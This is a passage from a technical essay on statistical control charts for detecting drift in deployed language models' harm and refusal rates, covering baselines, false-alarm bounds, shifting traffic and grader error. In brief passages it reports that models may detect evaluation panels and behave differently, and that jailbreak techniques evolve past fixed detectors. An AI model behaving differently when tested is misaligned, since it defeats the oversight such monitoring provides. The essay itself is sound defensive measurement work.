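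1. Subtract the average rate from each day's rate and divide by the binomial standard deviation for that day's batch size.
2. Take the absolute difference between each pair of neighbouring days.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, the average difference between two independent standard normal values. The result, σ_z, estimates how many times larger the real variation is than the binomial variation.
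4. Multiply the usual three-standard-deviation limits by σ_z.

If the data are truly binomial, σ_z is close to 1 and the limits barely change.

The effect can be large when batches are large. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of figures for patients seen within four hours at major emergency departments in England's National Health Service, with about 280,000 attendances a week. The average share seen within four hours is 95.3%. The binomial limits are ±0.12 percentage points around that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. For these data σ_z is about 10.7, which widens the limits to about ±1.3 points, and all 20 weeks fall inside.

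In the example where the harm rate alternates at random between 0.7% and 1.3%, σ_z would be about 1.2. The alarm threshold would rise from 12 harmful answers to 14, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The p′ chart has no proven false-alarm rate, because its limits rely on a normal approximation and an estimated σ_z. It also assumes that neighbouring days are independent. If they are positively correlated, the differences between them understate the overall variation, and the limits are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the centre line would be only 2.1 away, and the false-alarm rate would be 3.4% instead of 0.27%.

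An operator who needs a valid p-value can instead use the conformal p-value, which ranks today's rate among the rates from past days. It remains valid under any correlation within a day, as long as the days are exchangeable.

Both methods treat all past variation as normal. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that limits based on variation between batches work well only if that variation reflects the ordinary behaviour of the process. If a provider switches to a weaker model at busy times, and the baseline includes those times, the wider limits will hide the switching, which an operator might want to detect.

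### Testing each day given the previous ones

To recover the stronger bound when days are correlated, the operator has to test each result against the value predicted from previous days. In the autoregressive process with known β, the prediction for today is β times yesterday's value, and the p-value depends on how far today's value is from it. These differences, called residuals, are independent if the autoregressive model is right, so the p-values are valid given the past and the ARL is at least 1/α. If responses within a day are also correlated, the predicted distribution must include the extra variation this causes, or the p-values will still be invalid.

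A residual chart can be slow to detect lasting changes. After the first day of a shift, the previous day's value has shifted too, so the prediction absorbs a fraction β of the change. Schmid compared charts set to the same ARL of 500 periods. With β = 0.6 and a shift of one standard deviation of the daily shocks, the residual chart took 263 periods on average to raise an alarm, while a plain chart with the correct variance took 108. With β = −0.5, the residual chart was faster, at 19 periods against 74.

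The plain chart is therefore the better choice when daily rates are positively correlated and roughly Gaussian and the operator knows the variance. It detects lasting shifts sooner and still has an ARL of at least 1/α. Testing given the past is worth the slower detection when the dependence could take other forms, or when the operator needs a limit on false alarms that holds after any history.

Combining periods can also reduce correlation, for example by replacing 24 hourly tests with one daily test. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend this in moderation, because combining too many periods loses information. A daily total averages out the pattern within a day but delays detection of a fault that begins in the morning.

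## When normal behaviour is estimated from past data

An operator who estimates normal behaviour from a baseline sample usually keeps that sample and compares every later day with it. Any error in the baseline then pushes all the p-values in the same direction. If the baseline happens to contain too few harmful answers, ordinary days look worse than normal, and the chart raises extra false alarms for as long as the operator keeps that baseline.

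In the running example, suppose the true harm rate is 1% and the baseline has 5,000 responses. Each day, Fisher's exact test compares 500 new responses with it at α = 0.01. The baseline contains 50 harmful answers on average, but chance can move that number a long way:

| Harmful answers in the baseline | Alarm at | Actual false-alarm rate | ARL with this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 harmful answers | 3.1% | 32 days |
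| 50 | 12 | 0.52% | 192 days |
| 60 | 14 | 0.065% | about 1,550 days |

If responses are independent, about 2% of baselines contain 36 harmful answers or fewer, and about 9% contain 60 or more. The operator can't tell which kind of baseline they have, because they don't know the true rate.

### Why these p-values are not valid given the past

P-values that share a baseline need not be valid given the past, as Nguyen and Wang correctly remark in section 4.1, although their general theory in section 2.2 treats them as valid. The past includes the baseline, and when the baseline contains 36 harmful answers, the chance of an alarm tomorrow is 3.1% even though α is 1% and the batches are independent.

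Conditioning only on the earlier alarms, and not on the baseline, doesn't help either. A false alarm is evidence that the baseline happens to make false alarms more likely, so it raises the probability of another.

### Averaged over baselines, the ARL is still at least 1/α

The bound of 1/α still holds in a weaker sense. Suppose that every batch has the same size and that days are independent given the baseline. Let q be the false-alarm rate for a particular baseline. q varies between baselines, but its average is at most α because each p-value is valid on its own.

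Once the baseline is fixed, every day has the same chance q of a false alarm, so the run length is geometric with mean 1/q. The ARL over all baselines is therefore the average of 1/q. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) use the formula 1/q for Shewhart charts in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, and *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves it for a chart that tracks several measurements at once.

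Jensen's inequality implies that the average of 1/q is at least 1 divided by the average of q, because the curve 1/q bends upwards. A direct proof starts from a square, which cannot be negative:

(1 − q/α)²/q = 1/q − 2/α + q/α² ≥ 0, so 1/q ≥ 2/α − q/α².

Taking averages over baselines gives

ARL = E[1/q] ≥ 2/α − E[q]/α² ≥ 2/α − 1/α = 1/α.

If q is zero for some baselines, the charts built from them never raise a false alarm, and the bound holds trivially. For a given baseline, the average wait for the k-th alarm is k/q, so the same proof gives a lower bound of k/α. The proof also covers batch sizes drawn at random each day, because q can then be averaged over the sizes.

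Early false alarms don't become more likely on average either. The chance of m days without one is (1 − q)ᵐ, which is also convex in q, so its average over baselines is at least (1 − α)ᵐ. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can bring more early false alarms even where the ARL increases. That can happen when a chart uses an estimate as if it were the true value, because its average false-alarm rate may then exceed α, which a valid p-value prevents.

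### An example with 99 baseline scores

The gap between a chart's average behaviour over baselines and its behaviour with a particular baseline is easiest to see with a conformal p-value, which ranks today's score among the baseline scores. For example, a chart might have 99 baseline scores and receive one new score a day, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. At α = 0.01, the chart raises an alarm when the new score exceeds all 99.

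After m days without an alarm, the highest of the 99 + m scores so far must be one of the original 99. Every score is equally likely to be the highest, so

Pr(no alarm in m days) = 99/(99 + m).

On the first day, this gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The ARL is infinite because it is the sum, from m = 0 upwards, of the probabilities of no false alarm in the first m days, and that sum grows without limit. The median run length is only 99 days, because 99/(99 + 99) is one half. The chart has a 23% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and a 79% chance in the first year. Mei's criticism of the ARL is based on charts of this kind.

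For a given baseline, q is the chance that a new score exceeds the highest baseline score. q exceeds x only if all 99 baseline scores fall below the top fraction x of the distribution, which has probability (1 − x)⁹⁹. The actual ARL is therefore below 100 days for about 37% of baselines (0.99⁹⁹) and below 50 days for about 14% (0.98⁹⁹). One operator in ten gets more than eight false alarms a year, and another gets fewer than one every two years. The average over all operators is 3.65 a year, as the limit on expected false alarms requires.

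In this example, if there is a false alarm on day 1, the chance of another on day 2 rises to 2/101, or about 2%. If there are no false alarms in the first m days, the chance of one on the next day falls to 1/(100 + m).

### What the two-phase simulation measures

Nguyen and Wang simulate an extreme case of baseline reuse, in which the baseline is a single observation. That observation and one new observation each period are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each period, the chart divides the difference between the new observation and the baseline by √2, the standard deviation of that difference, and computes a two-sided p-value. At α = 0.01, the average run over 100 repetitions was 1,206 periods, with a standard error of 204.

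Nguyen and Wang compare this average with their weaker bound of 50.5, which it exceeds by a factor of almost 24. The average is this long because every difference contains the same baseline observation, which gives the differences for any two periods a correlation of 0.5. Schmid's calculation for that correlation gives an ARL of 1,190, which agrees with the simulation.

As in Schmid's example, the ARL varies widely around its average, here depending on how far the baseline observation lies from the true mean. About one baseline in 22 is at least two standard deviations away from it, which gives an ARL of 20 periods or fewer. The ARL is below 100 for about 19% of baselines, even though the average across baselines is above 1,000.

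### How much a larger baseline helps

The effect of estimating the baseline depends on its size relative to a day's batch. When a chart compares the average of a baseline of size N with that of a batch of size n, the correlation between days is n/(N + n). With equal sizes it is 0.5, as in the simulation. With a baseline ten times the batch it is 1/11, and Schmid's ARL for a correlation of 0.1 is 115 days, close to the 100 days expected with a known baseline. If the baseline mean is two standard errors off, the ARL is about 20 days with equal sizes, 51 with a baseline ten times the batch, and 90 with one a hundred times the batch.

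This explains a puzzling result in Nguyen and Wang's simulations of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of scores. With baselines of 20, 50 and 100 observations, the average run at α = 0.01 was 1,318, 1,466 and 1,664 periods, with standard errors of about 300, instead of approaching 100. The batches grew with the baseline, so the correlation stayed near 0.5.

For conformal p-values, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives the exact distribution of q. With n baseline scores it is a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. At α = 0.01 this gives:

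| Baseline scores | ARL averaged over baselines | Baselines with an ARL below 100 | Baselines with an ARL below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Infinite | 37% | 14% |
| 199 | 199 | 41% | 9% |
| 999 | 111 | 46% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 101 | 49% | Almost none |

With more data, the ARL rarely falls far below the target, but about half of all baselines still give an ARL slightly below it. If each score summarises a day, collecting 999 scores takes nearly three years.

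Rare events need especially large baselines. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) studies counts that are usually zero, as daily counts of a very rare harm would be. Even with 2,000 or 5,000 baseline observations, the ARL could differ significantly from its value with known parameters. The paper therefore provides adjusted limits that bring the ARL, averaged over baselines, back to its target.

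Gandy and Kvaløy warn that adjusting the chart so that its average run length across baselines meets the target "goes in the wrong direction". A few baselines with extremely long runs inflate the average, so bringing it down to the target makes the chart more sensitive. Operators whose baselines already cause too many false alarms then get even more.

The responses in a baseline also have to come from enough different days. If an operator collects 5,000 answers in one afternoon, they all reflect that afternoon's server conditions, and collecting more that afternoon will not average those conditions out.

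### Limits for the baseline in hand

A stricter approach guarantees a minimum ARL for a stated share of baselines, such as 90%. For a harm rate, the operator can replace the estimate with an upper confidence limit. With 50 harmful answers in 5,000, the 90% upper limit is about 1.2%. At that rate, a count of 50 or lower would occur one time in ten. The operator then calculates binomial p-values as if 1.2% were the normal rate.

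At least 90% of baselines produce an upper limit at or above the true rate. For these baselines, the binomial p-value is valid every day. If the days are independent, it is also valid given the results of earlier days, so the ARL for each of these baselines is at least 1/α.

In the running example, the alarm threshold rises from 12 harmful answers to 13, and the daily chance of detecting a doubled harm rate falls from 30% to about 21%. The method helps even when the upper limit is too low. For example, a baseline with 36 harmful answers has an upper limit of about 0.9%, which raises the threshold from 10 to 11 and lengthens the ARL from 32 days to 76.

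With conformal p-values, the same guarantee requires either more scores or a stricter alarm rule. If the chart raises an alarm only when today's score exceeds every baseline score, 230 scores are enough for 90% of baselines to have an ARL of at least 100 days, because the probability of a shorter ARL is 0.99²³⁰, just under 10%. With 999 scores, the operator can achieve this by raising an alarm at a p-value of 0.006 or below instead of 0.01.

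*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* adjusts every p-value so that, for 90% of baselines, the p-values are valid at all levels at once. With 1,000 baseline scores, a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.0046 and one of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. A Shewhart rule doesn't need the full adjustment because it uses only one level, but an operator who wants to combine p-values from several days may need it.

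Gandy and Kvaløy offer a more general method based on the bootstrap, which uses simulated samples to measure estimation error:

1. Estimate the normal distribution from the baseline.
2. Draw many simulated baselines from that estimate.
3. For each one, calculate the alarm threshold that an operator would choose from it, and the threshold that would really be needed if the original estimate were the truth.
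4. Use the differences between the two to choose a safety margin that is large enough in 90% of cases.

The adjustment was tested on Page's chart, which accumulates evidence over many periods, with a target average run length (ARL) of 100. With 50 baseline observations and no adjustment, only about half of the baselines gave an ARL that reached the target, and more than 20% gave one below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target, and the chart took only slightly longer to detect a real shift.

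The guarantee is approximate and depends on how realistic the simulated baselines are. When Gandy and Kvaløy drew data from an exponential distribution but used a bootstrap that assumed normal data, the chart fell short of its target. Resampling the observed data avoids that assumption. But a Shewhart chart depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a small baseline has few observations, so Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend simulating from a fitted model for such charts.

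This issue is easy to miss. Burger, for example, sets the limit of the proposed conformal chart from one set of calibration scores and calls α the "desired false alarm rate". But an operator with one calibration set may have a false-alarm rate well above or below α.

### Repeated runs of an unchanged model

An operator can also measure the false-alarm rate directly by running the test on a model that has not changed. Kaplan's instrument for detecting drift in a model's dispositions, published in October 2026, includes this check, called a null test. Each version of a model answered every question twice, in two independent samples. The true difference between the samples is zero, so any difference the instrument reports is noise.

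Kaplan ran the null test on 40 model versions. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for these questions excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one comparison for questions about accepting human oversight and in none for harmful requests.

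These results are reassuring, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If they are independent, two alarms in 40 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. For a test with no false alarms in n runs, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gives the 95% upper limit on the rate as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 22% after 12 runs. To lower that limit to 1%, an operator needs 299 runs without a false alarm, or nearly 150,000 responses with the 500-prompt panel.

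The runs must also vary in the ways real monitoring days do. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is about the size of the smallest drift the instrument could reliably detect under its best conditions. An operator who does all the null runs on one server in one afternoon would miss this variation and set the alarm threshold too low.

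The operator of an open-weight model can keep the original weights and repeat the null test at any time, but a customer of a hosted model has to trust that the provider changed nothing between runs.

### Baselines that already contain drift

All of these methods assume that the baseline shows normal behaviour. In Şenol's November 2026 study, it didn't. Three language models held 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of a budget, an inventory or something similar, with a question at every turn. Some conversations became harder at a scheduled point. Şenol set the detectors' alarm thresholds using the others, which stayed equally difficult throughout.

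Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in the conversations that stayed easy. When each request contained a correct summary of the current state instead of the full history, accuracy in those easy conversations was 82–86% after turn 20. The accumulated history was therefore lowering accuracy in the conversations that were supposed to define normal behaviour.

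Şenol wanted thresholds that would raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the conversations with constant difficulty. For accuracy, most configurations had no such threshold, because accuracy declined in those conversations too and set off the detectors. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier stable period to compare against.

Using another model's baseline didn't work reliably either. In a later check on the conversations with correct summaries, Şenol set an accuracy threshold on GPT-4o-mini, where it raised no alarms in 12 conversations of constant difficulty. The same threshold raised three alarms in 12 for Llama-3 70B.

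With daily data, drift in the baseline usually makes a chart raise too few alarms. Suppose the running example's baseline covers ten days and the harm rate doubled after the fifth. The baseline then contains about 75 harmful answers instead of 50, and the alarm threshold under Fisher's test rises from 12 to 16. The chart would detect the doubled rate on only about 5% of days, compared with 30% for a baseline without drift.

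An operator should therefore test the baseline for stability before using it. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) develops tests for suspicious sequences that don't assume a particular distribution. For instance, if nothing changed over ten days, the probability that the five highest values all fall in the last five days is 1 in 252. Such tests have little power when the baseline is short. They also can't detect a fault present from the first day, so someone still has to read a sample of the responses and decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

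### Rolling and growing baselines

Some operators replace the fixed baseline with a rolling one, such as the last 30 days. A baseline that is unrepresentative by chance then lasts only a month, but slow drift also enters the baseline, which makes the drift harder to detect.

Suppose the harm rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 300 days. The days in a 30-day rolling baseline are 15.5 days old on average, so today's rate is only about 0.05 percentage points above the baseline's. In a batch of 500 answers, that is about a quarter of one extra harmful answer. The chart is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing were changing, even though the harm rate eventually doubles. The chart also can no longer detect a sudden change after 30 days, because by then every day in the baseline comes after the change.

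A growing baseline keeps every past day. If the daily scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, all orderings of them are equally likely, so today's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, whatever the earlier ranks were. The conformal p-values are therefore valid given the earlier ranks, and it follows without the Jensen argument that the ARL is at least 1/α. Someone who knew the true distribution and saw the scores could still recognise an unlucky start, but its effect fades as more days are added.

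In *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, Gordon and Pollak (1997) apply this idea to charts that accumulate evidence. These charts use ranks and other quantities whose in-control distribution doesn't depend on the unknown baseline, such as each observation's difference from the first when only the mean is unknown. Gordon and Pollak prove that, under certain conditions and for high alarm limits, such a chart has approximately the same ARL as one built with the exact baseline.

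A growing baseline still absorbs drift, though a long clean history reduces the influence of newer days. An operator who wants a moving baseline can also keep the original and run a chart against each. If each chart uses α/2, the union bound keeps the daily chance of a false alarm at or below α, and the fixed-baseline chart can still detect a change too slow for the moving-baseline chart to detect.

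## When traffic or grading changes but the model does not

The refusal rate depends on what users ask as well as on the model, and the harm rate also depends on how the grader labels the answers. If traffic or grading changes, a baseline that accurately describes last month's behaviour can be the wrong comparison for today. A chart of either rate tests whether the rate has moved, which can happen without any change in the model.

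Suppose an unchanged model refuses 60% of sensitive requests and 1% of all others, and that 5% of requests are sensitive. The overall refusal rate is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.95%.

If a news event raises the sensitive share to 7%, the overall rate rises to 5.13%. At 10,000 responses a day, that increase is about six standard deviations, so the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm. The p-value is correct because the overall rate has changed, but engineers who investigate will find nothing wrong with the model. The bounds on the average run length (ARL) no longer apply because the null hypothesis of a 3.95% rate is now false.

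A change in traffic can also hide a change in the model. If the sensitive share rises to 7% while refusals of sensitive requests fall from 60% to 43%, the overall refusal rate stays at 3.95% and the chart shows no change. The model now answers about 400 of the day's 700 sensitive requests, when it would have answered 280 at the old refusal rate.

### How chatbot traffic changes

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. Over the nine months, programming became less common relative to society, culture and history, probably because existing users broadened their habits and less technical people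 joined. The paper ranks topics without giving their shares of traffic, so it doesn't show how much these shifts would have changed a refusal rate. It also cites an OpenAI study in which messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT use in a year.

An operator can allow for a weekly cycle by comparing Mondays with Mondays, but that does not correct for a trend. The mix of topics also depends on which users are active. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, programming accounts for 5.1% of conversations among the least active Bing Copilot users and 8.9% among the most active. If the most active users' share of traffic grows, the mix changes even if each user's habits stay the same.

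A new model can change what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants used ChatGPT for more sensitive topics over time, such as health and mental health, and that their range of topics widened markedly after the release of GPT-4o. When traffic and model change together, we can't tell from the date of a rise in refusals which one caused it.

These studies did not measure refusals, but a changing mix of requests may explain the rise in refusals in the logs that *RAW* analysed.

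### A false-alarm bound that survives changing traffic

An operator can keep the stronger bound of 1/α under changing traffic by testing against a ceiling on the failure rate instead of an average. A failure is a response of the kind the chart counts, such as a refusal. The operator sets the ceiling p* high enough that, while the model is unchanged, the next response has at most probability p* of being a failure, whatever the earlier responses were. The day's number of failures is then no more likely to reach any given level than a binomial count with rate p*.

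The proof uses coupling, which means building two random counts from the same random numbers so that one can never exceed the other:

1. Let πᵢ be the probability that response i is a failure, given everything before it. By assumption, πᵢ ≤ p*.
2. For each response, draw a fresh random number Uᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1, and count a failure if Uᵢ ≤ πᵢ. This reproduces the real process, because each response fails with the right probability after every history.
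3. Keep a second count that goes up by 1 whenever Uᵢ ≤ p*. Every failure in the first count also appears in the second, because πᵢ never exceeds p*.
4. The second count uses only independent random numbers and a fixed threshold, so it is binomial with rate p*.

If S is the real number of failures among the day's n responses and X is a binomial count with the same n and rate p*, it follows that

Pr(S ≥ k | everything before today) ≤ Pr(X ≥ k) for every k.

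The operator calculates the binomial p-value with p* as the normal rate. By the earlier proof, this p-value is valid given any history, so the ARL is at least 1/α. The batch size can vary from day to day, provided the operator fixes it before the day's first response.

Nguyen and Wang assume that the observations in each batch are independent draws from one distribution. The ceiling p* makes that assumption unnecessary, both within a day and between days. In the earlier example, where the harm rate switches at random between 0.7% and 1.3%, a p* of 1.3% is enough. The alarm threshold rises from 12 harmful answers to 14, the same as on Laney's p′ chart, but the ARL is now proven to be at least 100 days.

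Because p* must cover the worst harmless burst, the chart can miss smaller drift. If the sensitive share never exceeds 8%, the overall refusal rate of the unchanged model never exceeds 5.72%. With 10,000 responses and α = 0.01, setting p* to this rate raises the alarm threshold from 442 refusals to about 628. On an ordinary day with a 5% sensitive share, even a model that refused every sensitive request would produce only about 595 refusals, so the chart would miss the change on about eleven days in twelve.

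Short bursts of failures push the ceiling p* higher still, because it must bound the chance of failure after every possible sequence of earlier results. In the earlier example of repeated users, answers to the same user have a correlation of 0.3. After nine harmful answers in a row to one user, the chance that the tenth is harmful is about 80%, so p* would have to be at least that high. The operator can avoid this by drawing the batch at random, with replacement, from the whole day's log. The chance that the next draw is a failure is then an average of the failure rates that the day's log might have, so p* has to cover the worst normal day but not the worst run of requests within it.

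The bound does not cover days whose traffic exceeds the ceiling. Past data can suggest a value for p*, but future bursts may be worse than any so far, and a fault in the model may have caused a past peak.

### Why very large samples need a tolerance

With a million responses a day and a refusal rate of 4%, three standard deviations of the daily rate are only 0.06 percentage points. In the example, a rise in the sensitive share from 5.0% to 5.1% moves the rate that far. The chart will reliably detect such changes even though they aren't worth investigating.

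*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* describes a general solution in which the operator chooses the largest acceptable shift and a larger one that the chart should detect quickly, and is indifferent to shifts in between. The chart then has its target ARL at the largest acceptable shift instead of at no shift. For a Shewhart chart with normal data and an ARL of 100, the limits are 3.327 standard deviations from the centre if a shift of one standard deviation is acceptable, and 4.326 if a shift of two is. The ISO 7870-3 standard recommends charts based on the same idea. The paper also warns that a short baseline can miss seasonal patterns, and that adjusting a process in response to trivial alarms makes it more variable.

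The ceiling p* is a tolerance for counts. The operator should set it in percentage points, because a margin of two standard deviations shrinks as the sample grows. With a million responses and a ceiling of 4.5%, the chart raises an alarm when the observed rate reaches about 4.55%. If the true rate is 4.4%, it almost never raises an alarm, even with a larger sample.

### Separating the model from the traffic

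A tolerance reduces false alarms without showing what caused a change. To find the cause, the operator has to compare similar requests.

One way is to keep a separate chart for each type of request and calculate each p-value from the number of requests of that type. On the day when refusals of sensitive requests fall to 43%, the chart for sensitive requests shows about 302 refusals out of 700, where an unchanged model would average 420. That is nine standard deviations below normal, although the overall rate has not moved. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found a similar advantage when monitoring graded answers from an AI assistant. Monitors for individual topics detected a mild fall in quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a strong grader checked 30% of the answers.

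Separate charts for each type of request assume that the refusal rate within each type stays constant. If users move from mild sensitive questions to extreme ones, refusals rise within the type. Finer types reduce this problem, but they leave fewer responses on each chart and require a stricter α to limit false alarms across all of them. Copilot's classification has about 300 combinations of topic and purpose, so 10,000 responses would average about 33 per combination. The tool that sorts requests must also stay the same and must not use the model's answers, or a change in the model could move requests from one type to another.

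Case-mix adjustment keeps a single chart but calculates the expected total from the day's mix of requests. With 700 sensitive requests and 9,300 others, an unchanged model would refuse 700 × 60% + 9,300 × 1% = 513 on average. The p-value compares the actual count with 513 instead of the usual 395. The coupling proof still works with a separate ceiling for each type, although the second count then follows a Poisson binomial distribution. The adjusted total can still miss a fall in refusals of one request type if a rise in another offsets it.

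Both methods take the day's mix of requests as given. This assumption can fail if the model's answers affect the mix, for example when users reword a request after a refusal. Using only the first request in each conversation avoids the problem.

Baseline responses can be reweighted without sorting requests into fixed types. Each response's weight is the current frequency of its kind of request divided by the baseline frequency. If sensitive requests rise from 5% to 7% of traffic, each baseline response to a sensitive request counts 1.4 times and every other response about 0.98 times. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights in conformal p-values. A classifier estimates the weights by learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and triggers the reweighting when they begin to shift.

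The null hypothesis in *WATCH* is that the model's behaviour on a given input is unchanged and the weights are correct, so a bad estimate of the weights can also cause an alarm. No weighting can correct for a kind of request that the baseline never contained, and the method is meant to raise an alarm in that case. Prinster and colleagues attribute an alarm to an extreme shift in traffic if both monitors raise it, and to changed behaviour if only the main one does.

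Prinster and colleagues originally stated that the weighted p-values are independent in control, then found a counterexample with three observations. The proof now also requires "bag sufficiency", an assumption missing from the first four versions of the paper. It means that once the collection of past observations is fixed, their order gives no further information about the next one. This holds if requests are independent draws before and after the shift, but real traffic comes in bursts, when the latest requests best predict the next one. The implementation also stops adding new points to the baseline once reweighting starts. Later p-values then share a baseline, so the theorem's independence result does not seem to apply to them.

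In tests, the weighted monitor avoided the alarms that an unweighted one raised after a harmless shift in medical survey data. On images with altered brightness, it adapted to mild changes and raised an alarm for the most severe ones. None of these tests involved a language model.

An operator with a frozen copy of the original system can avoid estimating weights. The operator sends each live prompt to both the deployed model and the frozen copy, and charts only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. If nothing has changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, whatever users ask. The p-value therefore comes from a binomial distribution with probability ½ and is valid conditional on past data. Sequential audits of two models use the same pairing. The method doubles the computation, and a customer of a hosted model usually can't freeze a copy. With very large samples,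 the method also needs a tolerance because it can detect trivial differences.

For each method, the table shows how many standard deviations the chart's result is from its expected value in the example. The example assumes 10,000 live requests a day and a panel of 500 prompts that the model normally refuses 60% of the time.

| Chart | Sensitive share rises to 7%, model unchanged | Same rise, but refusals of sensitive requests fall to 43% | What the chart assumes |
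|---|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal rate | 6.1 above | 0 | The mix of requests is constant |
| Sensitive requests only | 0 | 9.1 below | The refusal rate within the type is constant |
| Total adjusted for case mix | 0 | 7.3 below | The normal rate for every type is known and constant |
| Frozen reference on the same prompts | 0 | 5.1 below | The reference system really is unchanged |
| Fixed panel of sensitive prompts | 0 | 7.7 below | The panel resembles what users send |

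### What a fixed panel misses

A fixed test panel is the simplest way to remove the effect of traffic, but it becomes less representative with age. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied attempts to get around chatbots' safeguards over ten months. The share of attempts that a baseline detector caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, with its false positive rate held at 0.1%. The paper tested a detector rather than a panel, and covered only general-purpose attacks that fit in a single message. But a panel frozen at the start would not have included the later attacks, so its harm rate could have stayed at 1% while users found new ways to get harmful answers.

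A model may also behave differently on a panel than with users. Rao and colleagues cite work in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and a list of 500 blunt harmful requests looks like a test. A provider that trains on customers' requests could eventually train on the panel too, which would improve the panel's results without making the model safer for anyone else.

An operator can reduce these problems by writing panel prompts that resemble real requests, sending them through the same route as users' requests and replacing some of them regularly. The operator has to measure a baseline for new prompts before adding them to the chart, or the change in the panel will look like drift. Charting live traffic alongside the panel also helps. If only the live chart raises an alarm, the cause may be the traffic or a fault that the panel does not cover, and the quickest way to find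 out is to read a sample of the flagged answers.

### Errors by the grader

Even with a perfect panel, the chart records what the grader reports. If h is the true harm rate, m the share of harmful answers that the grader misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

graded harm rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

With a true harm rate of h = 1%, a grader miss rate of m = 20% and a false-positive rate of f = 2%, the graded harm rate is 2.78%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If f rises to 3%, the graded rate rises to 3.77%, which is higher than the 3.56% that would result if the true harm rate doubled and f stayed at 2%.

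Some graders make far more errors than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compared a grader's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 answers that people judged safe and missed 3 of the 186 they judged unsafe. In all 43 false flags, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. A model that began to explain its refusals in more detail could therefore appear to have become more harmful.

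A constant grader error rate makes the chart less sensitive, but the p-values remain valid if the same grader labelled the baseline. At the error rates in *SARSteer*, a true harm rate of 1% would give a graded rate of about 14.5%. If the errors were random, the running example's chart would detect a doubled harm rate on about 3% of days, compared with 30% for a perfect grader.

A grader's error rate also depends on what it is grading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model graders were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance. More questions about finance could therefore change the graded harm rate even if the true rate stayed constant. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this kind of problem, in which a fixed grader agrees less with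 people because the cases have changed.

A harmless change in how a model writes may also alter the grader's error rate, so an alarm on a graded chart does not prove that the model became more harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests. An automatic grader had flagged every answer as harmful, but people judged 5,205 of them (78%) to be harmless. Other graders' accuracy on these answers varied with the model, the type of attack and the subject, and was often close to chance. These cases were unusually hard, because the paper left out answers that the first grader had passed and many came from attacks that try repeatedly until a grader flags something, so accuracy on ordinary traffic should be higher.

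The worst-case ceiling can also cover grading errors. If the true harm rate is at most 1% and the grader never flags more than 3% of harmless answers, the graded rate is at most 3.97%. The operator can use that as p* and keep the ARL bound. But if the grader normally flags only 2% of harmless answers, the true harm rate could double from 1% to 2% without pushing the graded rate above the ceiling.

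### When the grader changes

A language model used as a grader can change without notice, like the model it grades. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set, but the difference was small and uncertain on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

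Zhang and Yang suggest a remedy for each kind of change. If all scores move together, the operator can recalibrate. If the order of the items changes, the items need rescoring, because recalibration can't recover the old scores. If the grader can no longer tell good items from bad, the operator should not use it. The new Mistral could still tell them apart when it reviewed code, so a grader's record on one task is weak evidence about another. None of these tests used safety labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about essay marking. In four of its five comparisons between versions, agreement with the reference scores changed measurably, but in no consistent direction.

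The grader's instructions matter as much as its version. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked models to judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the flips from rerunning the same prompt. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32–71%, almost all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so flip rates are probably lower on ordinary data. Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel in a daily rate.

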